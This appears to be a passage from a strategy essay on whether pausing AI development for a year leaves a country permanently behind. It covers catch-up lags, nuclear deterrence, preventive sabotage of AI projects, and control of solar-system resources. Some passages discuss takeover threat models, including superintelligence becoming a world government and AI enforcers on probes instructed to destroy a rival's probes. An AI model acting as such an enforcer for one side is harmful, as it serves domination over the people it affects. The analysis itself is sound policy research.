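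Followers seem to need much less computing power than leaders did. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its open model Kimi K2.5 with less than an eightieth of the computation that the American company xAI had used for Grok 4 about six months earlier. The two models score almost the same on Epoch's index, at 148 and 147. Epoch marks its estimate for Grok 4 as speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different, but the comparison is still encouraging for the one who paused.

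The United States has tried to slow China down by restricting exports of advanced AI chips. Davidson thinks extending these controls is the most plausible way for a bloc to outgrow its rivals. The effect of the controls so far is hard to separate from other causes. Epoch AI estimates that most of the leading Chinese models used less than a tenth of the computation of GPT-5, as one would expect if chips were scarce. But OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss-120b, used about as much as the Chinese models, and export controls don't limit OpenAI. Chinese developers also had much less money. The Next Web reports private AI investment of $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States. Epoch's average lag of seven months covers a period when controls were in place, and nobody knows how long the lag would have been without them.

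Export controls might matter more if AI did most of the world's work. A company can sometimes match a competitor's test scores with relatively few chips, but it needs far more chips to run millions of AI workers. A country could therefore be seven months behind in the quality of its AI but much further behind in the amount of work its AI can do.

None of these followers had paused. DeepSeek and Moonshot kept their researchers, chips and customers, and did original work as well as copying, so we can't infer from their lags how quickly a company could copy after stopping for a year.

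*Who Does Withholding Delay?* separates three delays: the time until someone releases a comparable model, the time until a particular user can switch to it, and the time until people put it to work. For example, an AI that finds flaws in software protects nobody until people have tested and installed the fixes. The lags above measure only the first of these delays, and they leave out any period when the leader used a model privately before releasing it. For industry, the last delay is probably the longest, since a robot design produces nothing until someone has built the factory.

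The table below gives the output gap if a follower's whole economy lagged the leader's by as much time as the best AI models from a group of followers lag today.

| Follower's lag | Output gap at 3% growth | If output doubles every year | If output doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (open models, 2026) | 1.01 | 1.26 | 16 |
| 7 months (Chinese models, average) | 1.02 | 1.5 | 128 |
| 14 months (Chinese models, longest) | 1.04 | 2.2 | 16,384 |

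With yearly doublings, a pauser that cut its lag from twelve months to seven by copying would reduce its rival's advantage from a factor of 2 to 1.5. With monthly doublings, the same seven-month lag would leave it behind by a factor of 128. To reduce that to 1.5, it would need to cut its lag to about two and a half weeks, and no AI developer has shown that it can consistently copy a competitor that quickly. Copying is also unusually easy today, because the leaders sell access to their models and publish some of their methods. A rival that wanted to keep the pauser behind could stop doing both.

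## How a smaller economy becomes a weaker military

A rival whose economy has grown to twice the size of the pauser's can afford twice as many weapons, but it still has to design and build them, deliver them to its armed forces, train with them and use them well. AI would shorten some of these steps much more than others.

### From output to armed force

An arsenal is built up over many years of spending, so it grows more slowly than a booming economy. Suppose two equal powers each spend 3% of output on weapons, which lose 5% of their value a year, and neither economy has grown much for decades. One then pauses for a year while the other's output doubles. By the end of the year, the rival's arsenal is worth only about 2% more than the pauser's. If both economies had already been doubling every year for a long time, most weapons would be new, and the rival's arsenal would be worth 19% more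 after the pause and 51% more a year later, with both economies doubling again. The military gap takes several years to match the twofold gap in output.

Governments can also choose to spend more. In the first example, if the rival raised its military spending from 3% of output to 30%, its arsenal would be about 1.7 times the pauser's by the end of the year. If the pauser also raised its spending to 30% of its smaller output, the ratio would be about 1.15. Over a single year, the pauser's willingness to arm matters more than its lost growth. These ratios compare only spending, though, and one weapon designed with better AI may be as effective as several older ones.

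AI could shorten design more than any other step. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold, even without better robots. At the two rocket-launch companies he examines, research and development takes 28–48% of spending and administration another 21–22%. Both are mostly desk work. Even if AI did all of it for free, manufacturing, the remaining 31–51% of spending, would limit the saving to a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut therefore also requires manufacturing costs to fall by 70–80%. Pimpale thinks much of that is possible because the price of bought-in parts also consists largely of research and testing. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth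 of components.

Large weapons have taken much longer to build than to design. Shipbuilders formally began the first Columbia-class submarine, which will carry American nuclear missiles, in 2020 and expect to finish it in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). Some of that time goes on paperwork and design changes, which AI might speed up, but shipbuilders also have to make, weld and test very large pieces of steel.

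Fielding a weapon and learning to fight with it depend on organisations as well as engineering, as the political scientist James Fearon discusses in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). An AI might have brilliant ideas for a drone swarm, but a military still has to make thousands of decisions about factories, units and tactics, and the people making them disagree and withhold information. Fearon suspects that AI will bring the biggest military gains to whichever country reorganises its defence industry best, which is mostly a political achievement. A robot army would avoid part of the delay in learning to fight, since engineers could copy one trained machine's software to all the others, but its commanders would still need exercises to find out whether the machines behave as expected.

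Fearon guesses that better targeting will help defenders more than attackers, because attackers have to cross ground where defenders can see and shoot them. Cyber weapons may also discourage attacks, because a general who suspects that an enemy has penetrated his systems can't be sure a complicated operation will work.

### How well wealth predicts victory

Political scientists often measure relative strength with the capability ratio, which is one side's share of the two sides' combined people, industry and armed forces. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that it predicts how military disputes end barely better than random guessing. They then used machine learning to combine the same data differently, and the new score predicted outcomes about ten times better. Resources do seem to matter, but a ratio such as the output gap doesn't directly give a country's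 chance of winning.

Total output predicts military power better when combined with output per head. *The power of nations* (Beckley, 2018) argues that total output exaggerates the strength of poor, populous countries because they spend so much of it on feeding, policing and protecting their own people. Britain won the Opium Wars with a force of 7,000 against a Chinese army of 800,000, although China's output was more than twice Britain's. Beckley estimates a country's net resources by multiplying its output by its output per head, and this measure predicts the outcomes of great powers' wars and disputes over the past 200 years more accurately than total output does. In an earlier study, summarised in The Wilson Quarterly (2010), he found that democracy and Western culture explained little about military power once he held output per head constant. Vietnam is the clearest exception, because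 the much richer side lost.

On this measure, which multiplies output by output per head, a pause does more damage than the output gap suggests. If the two countries start out equal and the rival's output doubles while its population stays the same, its net resources become four times the pauser's. The measure is based on economies in which people did the work, but it arguably applies even more strongly to an automated economy, which would have a lot left over after meeting its citizens' needs. However, winning disputes more often falls far short of being able to dominate the world.

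### How long a lead has to be

Kokotajlo's conjecture that a lead of four months to three years would be decisive comes from dividing his 30 years for the industrial age by how much faster technology advances:

lead needed = 30 years / speed-up

If we use economic growth as a rough measure of progress, an economy that doubles every year advances about 23 times faster than one growing at 3% a year, so the lead needed for a decisive advantage is about 1.3 years. If industrial-age growth was nearer 2%, it is about ten months. A one-year pause in the opening case would be about at the conjecture's threshold for a decisive lead.

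The conjecture assumes that a 30-year lead in technology has been enough for military dominance in the past. Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, supports this with several cases. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thinks one of the new ships could have defeated a whole fleet of the old. A fighter plane could shoot down as many planes 30 years older as it had ammunition for. Small, advanced countries conquered large empires. He also thinks any great power of 1910 could have taken over Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers hadn't stood in its way. He puts the odds at about nine to one that Germany in 1939 could have defeated the entire world of 1910.

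The naval and air cases show that a new weapon can win battles, but a country that has sunk every other fleet still has to land an army and govern the people it defeats. Colonial powers did conquer territory, but they were fighting societies that had not industrialised. No industrial power has been 30 years ahead of all the others, so the central claim has never been tested directly.

One reader objected that the German army of 1939, sent back to 1910, would soon stop moving because it had too little fuel and ammunition in reserve and the industry of 1910 could not have made enough of either. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have taken Western Europe before its economy collapsed, or reorganised its industry within a year or two and then conquered the world. The reader still expected the tanks to run out of petrol. A real leader in the AI age would still have its factories, so the objection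 applies mainly to a leader that depends on foreign suppliers and cuts itself off from them.

The same reader pointed to Afghanistan, where in 2001 the United States faced fighters whose serious weapons came mostly from a war that ended in 1989. American forces were far stronger, but the war ended in political defeat for the United States. Kokotajlo agreed, though he wasn't sure what this implied for AI.

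The lead needed to win a war may not shrink in proportion as research speeds up, because armies, ships and occupations may not speed up as much. A 30-year lead leaves time for a ten-year war, but a leader that is four months ahead has to win within four months, or at least disable its opponent's industry, before the opponent has weapons as good as its own. In the discussion of *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo himself wished for data showing that the lead needed had fallen as new ideas came faster, but nobody appears to have collected any.

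### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States did not use its early monopoly on nuclear weapons to dominate the Soviet Union. It was the only nuclear power from July 1945, when it tested the first atomic bomb, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. It also had by far the largest economy, which the war had not damaged. Soviet influence in Europe still grew. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The United States responded by flying in food and coal.

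One reason the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons was that it had built very few bombs. Historians put the stockpile at about nine in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, with few aircraft able to carry them. The American armed forces had shrunk from about twelve million people to under two million, and the Soviet army could have answered an attack by occupying much of Western Europe. American leaders also thought they had more time. In 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency still considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Some Americans argued for a preventive war, but the government never adopted the idea. In 1946 it offered to put atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union refused.

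The US nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is only a partial test of Kokotajlo's conjecture, because a four-year lead in one weapon is much less than a 30-year lead in everything. It does show that a leader can fail to turn a breakthrough into usable power before its rival catches up. That might reassure a country that pauses, but a rival with automated factories might build thousands of weapons in four years instead of a few hundred, and its government may be less restrained than Washington was in 1948.

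### Why a few surviving weapons are enough

Once both sides have nuclear weapons, the link between economic size and military power becomes much weaker. Before 1945, a state had to defeat its enemy's army before it could destroy its enemy's cities, so the larger economy usually had the advantage. A nuclear state can destroy cities without first winning a battle. North Korea has a tiny economy, less than half of South Korea's population and 7% of America's, yet its nuclear forces make it very hard to invade. Fearon says that nuclear weapons have turned conflicts between great powers from wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, into auctions. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome may win even if it is weaker.

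The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States can't dictate to Russia because Russia has nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment, made this comparison in an interview with 80,000 Hours. If a 15-fold advantage isn't enough against a nuclear state, a twofold output gap after a year's pause isn't either.

Deterrence needs only a secure second strike, meaning that enough weapons would survive an attack to do unacceptable damage in return. Winter-Levy noted that a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. If the pauser has ten submarines at sea and the rival has a 95% chance of sinking each one, the rival has only a 60% chance of sinking all ten. If the pauser also has 100 mobile missile launchers, even a 99% chance of destroying each one gives the rival only a 37% chance of destroying all the launchers.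 These calculations assume that each attack succeeds or fails independently, and a flaw that exposed every submarine at once would be much worse for the pauser.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike is tempting. If π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of attacking, then winning has to be worth at least

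V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π.

Suppose an attacker loses 1 unit by attacking and another 100 if the attack fails and the victim retaliates. With a 99% chance of success, attacking is worthwhile if victory is worth more than about 2 units. With a 50% chance, victory must be worth more than 102, and with a 1% chance, more than 10,000. The paper argues that the risk of retaliation doesn't restrain an AGI race in this way, because the winner would dominate the loser in every domain and leave it unable to retaliate. On that view, waiting makes no one safer. But this assumes that AGI defeats a nuclear deterrent, a point on which Fearon and Pimpale disagree.

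### Whether AI could erode deterrence

Pimpale thinks a country with a large AI lead might one day be able to carry out a disarming strike. He bases this on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of a weapon with the cost of defeating it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, defence is too expensive. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million, building interceptors becomes worthwhile. He imagines radar satellites that spot the wakes of submarines, underwater drones that follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop any missiles that survive the strike. More precise missiles could also carry smaller warheads. He estimates that such an attack might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which might weaken the taboo on using nuclear weapons.

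The price advantage could easily disappear. Most interceptors in orbit are in the wrong place at any given moment. If the leader needed ten interceptors for each missile, both sides would again spend $1 million per missile, even before the pauser added cheap decoys. The argument also assumes that the leader's costs fall tenfold while the pauser's don't fall at all. A pauser that stopped only research would keep its existing AI, which could make its own missiles cheaper.

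Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, are more sceptical than Pimpale. Seawater blocks most radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided underwater. A shield that might stop North Korea's missiles, though not Russia's, could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years. Striking the enemy's commanders may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order their captains to fire if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system to trigger retaliation automatically. Nobody can rehearse a disarming strike, so a president would have to trust that an AI had found every weapon. Fearon adds that a country facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's ports and cities.

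A pauser might not be able to update its weapons fast enough. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* warns that if science speeds up enough, a country that takes a decade to modify its submarines may be unable to stay ahead of new ways to defeat them. Science advisers to the Nuclear Threat Initiative worried that fast commercial innovation could undermine plans to replace Cold War weapons with newer versions of the same weapons (NTI 2025). But Lalwani described countermeasures that need no advanced technology, such as covering roads with netting, building dummy launchers, or driving the real ones faster. A pauser could do all of this within months, without AI research.

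Even a false belief that deterrence is failing would be dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that the mere impression that an enemy can find and destroy a state's weapons might undermine deterrence. A frightened government might then adopt launch on warning or let machines make more of its decisions. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) expects that states may build AI further into nuclear command in the hope of an advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that this would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) reports that the United States, China and Russia are already enlarging or upgrading their arsenals to fill what they see as gaps in deterrence.

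Taken together, this work suggests that a nuclear-armed pauser could safely fall a year behind with its present forces, unless its rival's AI advanced extraordinarily fast. But deterrence doesn't protect everything the pauser cares about. Fearon thinks early users of AI may be able to seize disputed territory, giving the example of China disabling American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. An American pause might therefore endanger Taiwan far more than the United States. Countries without nuclear weapons would have to rely on allies for protection, and a paused company would have to rely on its government.

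### Striking before being overtaken

A state that expects to become weaker may be tempted to attack while it is still strong. Suppose two equal powers are dividing 100 units. In a war, each expects to win a share equal to its share of their combined output, and each loses 10 units in the fighting. If the pauser fights now, it can expect to end up with 40. After a year in which its rival's output doubles, it can expect only 23 from a war, so the rival needs to offer it only slightly more than that to avoid one. Fighting now looks better unless the pauser trusts the rival to be generous later, and nobody can make a stronger power keep its promises. If the war is nuclear and each side would lose 50 or more, the pauser gains nothing by fighting now, so the temptation disappears.

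A pauser can also end its pause, which would do it less harm than a war. As long as restarting would still close most of the gap, it has less reason to attack than a country that is falling behind against its will. The greater danger may be that its rival, once ahead, strikes or sabotages the pauser to keep it from restarting. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge that a war over AGI is unlikely, but more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. A RAND study described in the newsletter Import AI (2025) concludes that preventive attack is most likely when leaders expect explosive growth and a lasting advantage for whoever gets there first. The assumptions that make a pauser fall so far behind therefore also make an attack more likely.

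An attack on a country's AI industry could fall short of war. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, lists possible targets including data centres, chip plants, power stations, AI models and researchers. The methods range from missile strikes to hacking, sabotage and assassination. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates during its conflict with the United States. Nuclear weapons may deter a rival from destroying a whole AI industry, but they are unlikely to deter it from corrupting a training run in a way that could pass for an accident.

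*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes turning this danger into a source of stability. Under its proposal, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states threaten to sabotage any rival project that looks likely to give its owner dominance. A pausing state that could credibly make this threat might force its rival to slow down too, without any agreement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that the threat works only if each side can see and reach what the other is building. Both are probably possible while the best AI needs many thousands of chips, but that could change.

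*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also objects that nobody knows at what point a rival's progress would justify an attack, and that a country that reaches superintelligence before being attacked can then prevent an attack. Pimpale likewise thinks sabotage would work only before the leader has trained its most capable systems. As a pause went on, the pausing country would therefore need its threat of sabotage more, but the threat would be less likely to work.

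A state that stops also gives its rival less reason to sabotage it, provided the rival believes it has really stopped. Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of the collection that the greatest danger is a long period when nobody is sure how close anyone is to AGI. Pausing before AGI arrives could prolong that uncertainty. A state that pauses can reduce its exposure by using part of the year to protect itself. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making AI infrastructure harder to cripple instead of racing to be first. A country that has paused its research can do that work without delaying anything else.

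## When a temporary gap becomes permanent

If both economies have the same growth ceiling, the pauser catches up soon after its rival reaches it. But a country that develops late can learn to build the same machines as its rival and still find that the rival owns the asteroids it needs to build them from. Once both have the best technology that physics allows, output depends on what each has to work with:

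final output = output per unit of resources × resources held

If the pauser and its rival get the same output from each unit of energy, land and raw materials, the pauser's share of output equals its share of those resources. The gap becomes permanent if the rival uses its lead to take a larger share of them, or to stop the pauser from growing.

### The rest of the sun's energy

Nearly all the resources that nobody yet owns are in space. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light, so a rival that captured 1% of the sun's output would have about 22 million times as much energy as all the sunlight falling on Earth. In his Forethought essay, Davidson asks whether a country could use a temporary lead to take these resources, and his answer depends on how countries would divide them.

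Suppose each country takes resources in proportion to its output. Davidson imagines that the United States has reached 90% of world output through better technology. If nobody went into space, other countries would catch up once American technology reached its limits. But if the United States took 90% of the solar system's resources first, its lead would become permanent, though no larger.

If the two powers in the opening case divided the solar system in this way at the end of the year, the pauser would permanently hold a third of it instead of half. The pauser would lose a sixth of the solar system from a year's delay, while humanity as a whole would lose one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies.

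Accelerating growth makes the timing worse, because the gap peaks when the rival reaches the limits of what Earth can support and has the most reason to expand into space. If the division happened when the rival was eleven times as large, as in the earlier example, the pauser would get 8%.

The other possibility is a winner-takes-all race, in which a country with a modest lead takes nearly everything. Davidson's example is a country with 60% of world output that gets more than 90% of the solar system's resources. Economists who study contests often assume that the ratio of the two sides' shares equals the ratio of their strengths raised to some power n. When n is 1, each side gets its proportional share. For a country with 60% of output to win 90% of the resources, n would have to be about 5.4. This table gives the pauser's share after one of two equal powers pauses for a year.

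| Rival's growth during the year | Pauser's share if n = 1 | If n = 3 | If n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 49% | 48% | 43% |
| 30% | 43% | 31% | 7% |
| 100% | 33% | 11% | 0.1% |

Nobody knows what n would be in space. Davidson finds a winner-takes-all race plausible but leaves the question open.

### Could one side take nearly everything?

Suppose a rival country puts one square kilometre of solar collectors into orbit around the sun, at Earth's distance, and uses their power to mine asteroids and build more collectors. A very large fleet of this kind is called a Dyson swarm. Capturing all the sunlight at that distance would take about 58 doublings. After 27 doublings the collectors would catch as much light as Earth does, and the last seven would add more than 99% of the total. If the collectors doubled every year, this would take 58 years. To finish during a one-year pause, they would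 have to double about every six days. Starting with more collectors or putting them closer to the sun would save some doublings, while overheating and shortages of rare materials would slow the work.

Rapid copying alone therefore doesn't produce a single winner. If two powers start with equal equipment one year apart and their collectors double every year, the earlier one ends up with two thirds of the sunlight, the same as the proportional result. For the earlier one to get 90%, the collectors would have to double every 115 days, and for 99%, every 55 days.

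A country that starts late can also make up for lost time by starting with more equipment. Suppose the rival's first collectors cost $1 billion. If they doubled once over the next year, matching them would then cost $2 billion, which any large country could afford. If they doubled every month, matching them would cost about $4 trillion, and the pausing country might not be able to build and launch that many.

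The pauser also has to be able to leave Earth. A rival that already had a self-sustaining base in space might try to fill the orbits around Earth with debris to stop anyone from following. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) concludes that this probably wouldn't work. A rocket leaving Earth now has roughly a one in two million chance of a collision that ends its mission. This risk is much lower than a satellite's because a rocket passes through the debris in about eight minutes, while a satellite stays in it for years. Even if accidental collisions made space 500,000 times more dangerous, 78% of rockets would get through, and each successful launch would cost at least 28% more.

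Deliberate debris would be worse. Forethought estimates that a million tons of it, broken into fragments of the most harmful size and spread over the worst altitudes, would make launches unworkable without better protection. That is almost seventy times the mass of everything now in orbit. Launching that much quickly or in secret would be hard, and shielding could protect the pauser's rockets. Debris also spreads around the planet, so the rival can't block one country's launches while keeping its own routes clear. These estimates come from a rough research note with simple models, but if they are about right, a rival would probably need weapons rather than debris to keep the pauser out.

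The first country to put solar collectors in space has no natural monopoly on sunlight. A latecomer could place its own collectors closer to the sun and shade the existing ones. The first country might then move its collectors inward too, and this could continue until they got too hot to work. The first country can keep its access to sunlight permanently only if it can defend its position or others agree to respect it.

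### Whether attackers or defenders would win

In a video for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin explained the AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of war between galaxies. Millidge imagines two civilisations that have reached the limits of technology, in galaxies 2.5 million light years apart. Each could focus laser beams powerful enough to destroy a planet. But an attacker would be aiming with information 2.5 million years old, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. A defender could protect its people by spreading them among billions of habitats that change course at random.

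Missiles travelling close to the speed of light could correct their aim in flight. But they would also be easier to stop, because the defender could see them coming and would only have to push them slightly off course. Invading ships would be very visible because they would have to slow down before arriving. Millidge concludes that defenders have a strong advantage, and Wiblin infers that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it.

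This conclusion doesn't carry over easily to a race within the solar system. Two collectors on opposite sides of the sun, at Earth's distance, are about 17 light minutes apart. An attacker would see its target as it was 17 minutes ago and hit it 17 minutes later. In those 34 minutes, a collector accelerating at a thousandth of a metre per second squared would move only about two kilometres, which may be less than its own width. People would also still be concentrated on one planet, where Wiblin says they are most vulnerable. American military planners already worry about fast attacks in orbit. According to *Offensive Dominance in Space* (2024), an article on the US Space Force's strategy, denying opponents the advantage of moving first is one of the service's three core principles.

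If defense were easier than attack, a pauser that already held part of the solar system could keep it, but its rival could also keep whatever it had seized during the pause. If attack were easier, the rival's early gains would be less secure, but the rival could use its lead to attack the pauser. A pauser with nothing in space has reason to worry in both cases.

### From the solar system to other stars

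Once two powers are sending probes to other stars, a year's lead matters much less. A rival's probe travelling at half the speed of light takes nearly nine years to reach the closest star system, about 4.4 light years away. A probe that leaves a year later can arrive at the same time by travelling at 56% of the speed of light. To reach a galaxy 2.5 million light years away at the same time as the rival, the later probe needs to travel only about one part in five million faster. Even if the rival arrived a year earlier, it would have only that year to build defences.

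More energy could give the rival faster probes. If the pauser's probes travelled at 99% of the speed of light, a rival that used twice as much energy per kilogram could send its probes at about 99.7% and reach that galaxy some 18,000 years sooner. But the pauser could match this speed by using more energy on each probe and sending fewer. It needs access to space and a reasonable share of the sun's energy. If its rival holds the whole solar system, the pauser may never launch anything. Davidson thinks a country with more than 99.9% of the solar system's resources could plausibly ensure that it eventually controlled everything beyond the solar system too.

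An unregulated race to the stars could be wasteful even if no single power won it. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) warns that settlers might burn much of a star's energy to make their probes slightly faster, although nobody knows how much they could usefully spend. It also argues that no central government could police the settlements, because if one conquered another, nearby galaxies might take millions of years to find out and respond.

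The paper proposes putting an AI enforcer, the "nightwatchman", on every probe. The enforcer would remain more powerful than anyone in the new settlement, and would stop the settlers from seizing other people's resources, creating suffering on a vast scale or building anything that could destroy the universe. Any probe that left the settlement would have to carry a copy. The enforcers would otherwise let people govern themselves, and might switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another.

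The proposal has serious drawbacks. A flaw shared by every enforcer could endanger all the settlements, while using many different designs would increase the chance that one of them failed. People would live under extensive surveillance, and a bad set of rules might last almost indefinitely. Forethought would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the enforcers would stick to their narrow task. It also thinks the final rules should be set only after careful reflection.

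The same technology could make one country's lead permanent. If the rival alone wrote the enforcers' rules, it could instruct them to protect its claims and destroy the pauser's probes. To do so, it would need to control all departures from the solar system while the pauser was still behind, but it wouldn't need to reach any star during the pause.

### Force, rules and ownership

A rival might still prevent the pauser from recovering without seizing the solar system. It could conquer the pauser, though a nuclear deterrent would make that very dangerous. Deterrence is less useful for protecting access to space. Suppose the rival banned launching cargo beyond Earth orbit without its permission, then shot down an uncrewed rocket. Few governments would start a nuclear war over that rocket or the next one. The pauser could respond by attacking the rival's satellites, which are fragile and expensive.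 The rival would therefore need enough weapons in orbit to stop launches and enough defences to survive the response. It would need both before the pauser resumed and closed the gap, and for as long afterwards as it wanted to exclude the pauser.

A rival could also gain a permanent advantage by writing the rules for space, where much of the law is unsettled. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 limits the territorial expansion of states, as Haqq-Misra (2023) discusses in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, but private ownership is less clear. The Space Settlement Institute, which campaigns on space property rights, argues in *Who Legally Owns the Land When SpaceX Builds a City* that the treaty contains no rule about it. MacAskill writes in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* that it is unclear which private uses of space resources would violate the treaty, and that current American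 policy is very permissive.

Who gets to own land and resources in space is becoming a practical question. In February 2026 SpaceX made a city on the moon its priority, aiming for an uncrewed landing as early as 2027. *Exploring New Frontiers in Space Policy and Property Rights* (2021), a chapter of the US government's Economic Report of the President, argues that private property rights are essential for long-term investment in space. That is a reasonable argument, but rules that reward whoever invests first would favour the country that hadn't paused.

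Being stronger can help a country negotiate a better treaty, even if nobody fights. In *The Political Economy of Subsidizing Space Commerce*, Francois and Polanco (2026) argue that this is why governments pay for research that helps their companies use force in space, even though international law makes the governments liable for the damage. The ability to fight lets a government push for better terms in the agreement that outlaws fighting. A country that lost half its relative strength by pausing might therefore sign a worse treaty, which could remain in force after the country regained its strength.

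Rewriting space law within a one-year pause would be difficult, though. Tricco and Leaua, who study space policy, see little political will for a new treaty. The most significant recent effort, the Artemis Accords, consists of bilateral agreements led by the United States. MacAskill's example of Intelsat, an international project to build the first global communications satellite network, suggests that such negotiations can take years. Its founders began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones five years later and brought them into force four years after that. A rival that wanted to lock in its advantage by treaty would have to persuade others to sign much faster, but it might not need a treaty. If AI improves very quickly, MacAskill thinks, whoever controls superintelligence might gradually turn into something like a world government.

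A rival might also make the gap permanent, though more slowly, by buying the pauser's assets. Buying land, mines and claims in space might give it a lasting advantage, but buying machines wouldn't, because the pauser could build more. Suppose the land, mines and claims are worth four years of the pauser's output, and the rival spends a fifth of its own output on them during a year in which its economy doubles. It would own about 7% of them by the end of the year. Prices would probably rise as it bought, and the pauser's government could tax the new owners or forbid the sales. The sellers could also use the money to buy shares in the rival's companies, which would give them part of its growth. To make the gap permanent this way, the rival would have to keep buying for many years and the pauser would have to keep allowing it.

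### Why the gap might still close

If one country's fleet is about to seize the solar system and dominate everyone else, other countries have strong reasons to stop it or launch their own, which would push the division back towards proportional shares. Davidson replies that the leader might promise not to violate their sovereignty, and AI could make that promise credible by enforcing it. The promise would protect the pauser's territory on Earth, but it might also persuade other countries to let the leader take nearly everything in space.

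The leader also has reason to share. MacAskill argues that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. The leader could share while giving up little, because even 1% of the sun's energy is millions of times more than Earth receives. That share would make the pauser's citizens extremely rich. But if the pauser had stopped to work out what humanity should do with the galaxies, 1% of the resources might give it very little say in the decision.

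A dominant group may not stay united. As with the trading blocs discussed earlier, a majority that outgrows everyone else sets an example that a smaller majority within it could follow. Davidson notes that fear of this may not stop anyone, since people stage coups even though a coup makes the next one more likely. Distance would make the group harder to hold together, because settlements around other stars would develop their own values and no government could discipline them quickly. A split might end the original leader's rule without helping the pauser, which the leader's quarrelling descendants could still shut out.

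Countries can reopen an agreement if its terms allow it. MacAskill recommends that new laws and institutions expire after a set time unless people approve them again. He points out that Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years. If the treaty dividing the solar system had an expiry date, a pauser that had caught up could renegotiate it from an equal position. However, advanced AI could also enforce an agreement indefinitely. A rival with a temporary lead would want that, so a pauser should want the treaty to expire.

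Confident predictions about permanent control also depend on technology that nobody has built. A viewer of Wiblin's video compared its assumptions with those of early aircraft designers, who expected planes to be as stable as boats and were surprised that pilots had to correct them constantly. New physics or new weapons could break a seemingly permanent hold on the solar system, but they could also destroy the defences a weaker pauser relied on to keep its share.

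## When one actor should pause anyway

Pausing for a year might leave an actor with a third of the solar system instead of half. If the actor wants the whole future to go well, pausing might still be right, because a year of thinking could make its third much more valuable.

### How much the reflection has to add

Say an actor will hold a share s of all resources if it carries on and a smaller share s′ if it pauses. It values each unit of resources at v in its own hands and at w in its rival's. Reflection teaches it to use resources better, which raises v by D. If it carries on, the future is worth

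s × v + (1 − s) × w,

and if it pauses, the future is worth

s′ × (v + D) + (1 − s′) × w.

Pausing is therefore better when

s′ × D > (s − s′) × (v − w).

The left side is what the pauser gains by using its remaining share better. The right side is how much worse the future is because the rival uses the share the pauser lost.

In the opening case, s is 1/2 and s′ is 1/3. If the pauser thinks its rival would do half as much good with each unit, the loss from pausing is 1/6 × v/2, or v/12. The gain is D/3, so D must be more than v/4, which means the year of reflection must add more than 25% to the value of the pauser's future. If the rival's output doubles every three months, s′ is only 1/17, and reflection must add more than 375%.

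For two actors that start out equal, the condition simplifies to

D / v > (G − 1) / 2 × (1 − w / v),

where G is the output gap at the end of the pause. The table gives the improvement that would justify a one-year pause.

| Rival's growth during the year | If the rival's use is worth nothing | If it is worth half as much | If it is worth 90% as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.5% | 0.75% | 0.15% |
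| 30% | 15% | 7.5% | 1.5% |
| Doubles every year | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| Doubles every three months | 750% | 375% | 75% |

If the rival would use resources just as well as the pauser, any gain from reflection justifies pausing, however fast the rival grows. At today's growth rates, an improvement of about 1% would justify pausing even for someone who thinks fairly badly of the rival.

Some of the larger improvements may be impossible. Reflection can add 375% only if the pauser would otherwise have achieved less than 21% of what its resources could yield. *Beyond Existential Risk* discusses two relevant views of value. On the first, value has an upper limit that is fairly easy to approach, so a future with a hundred billion happy, free and peaceful people might be close to the best possible. Reflection could then add little, but losing resources would also matter little, since that many people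 need only a tiny part of the solar system. On the second, the best uses of resources are orders of magnitude better than most others, so a society that hasn't found them could gain far more than 375% if it could find them within a year.

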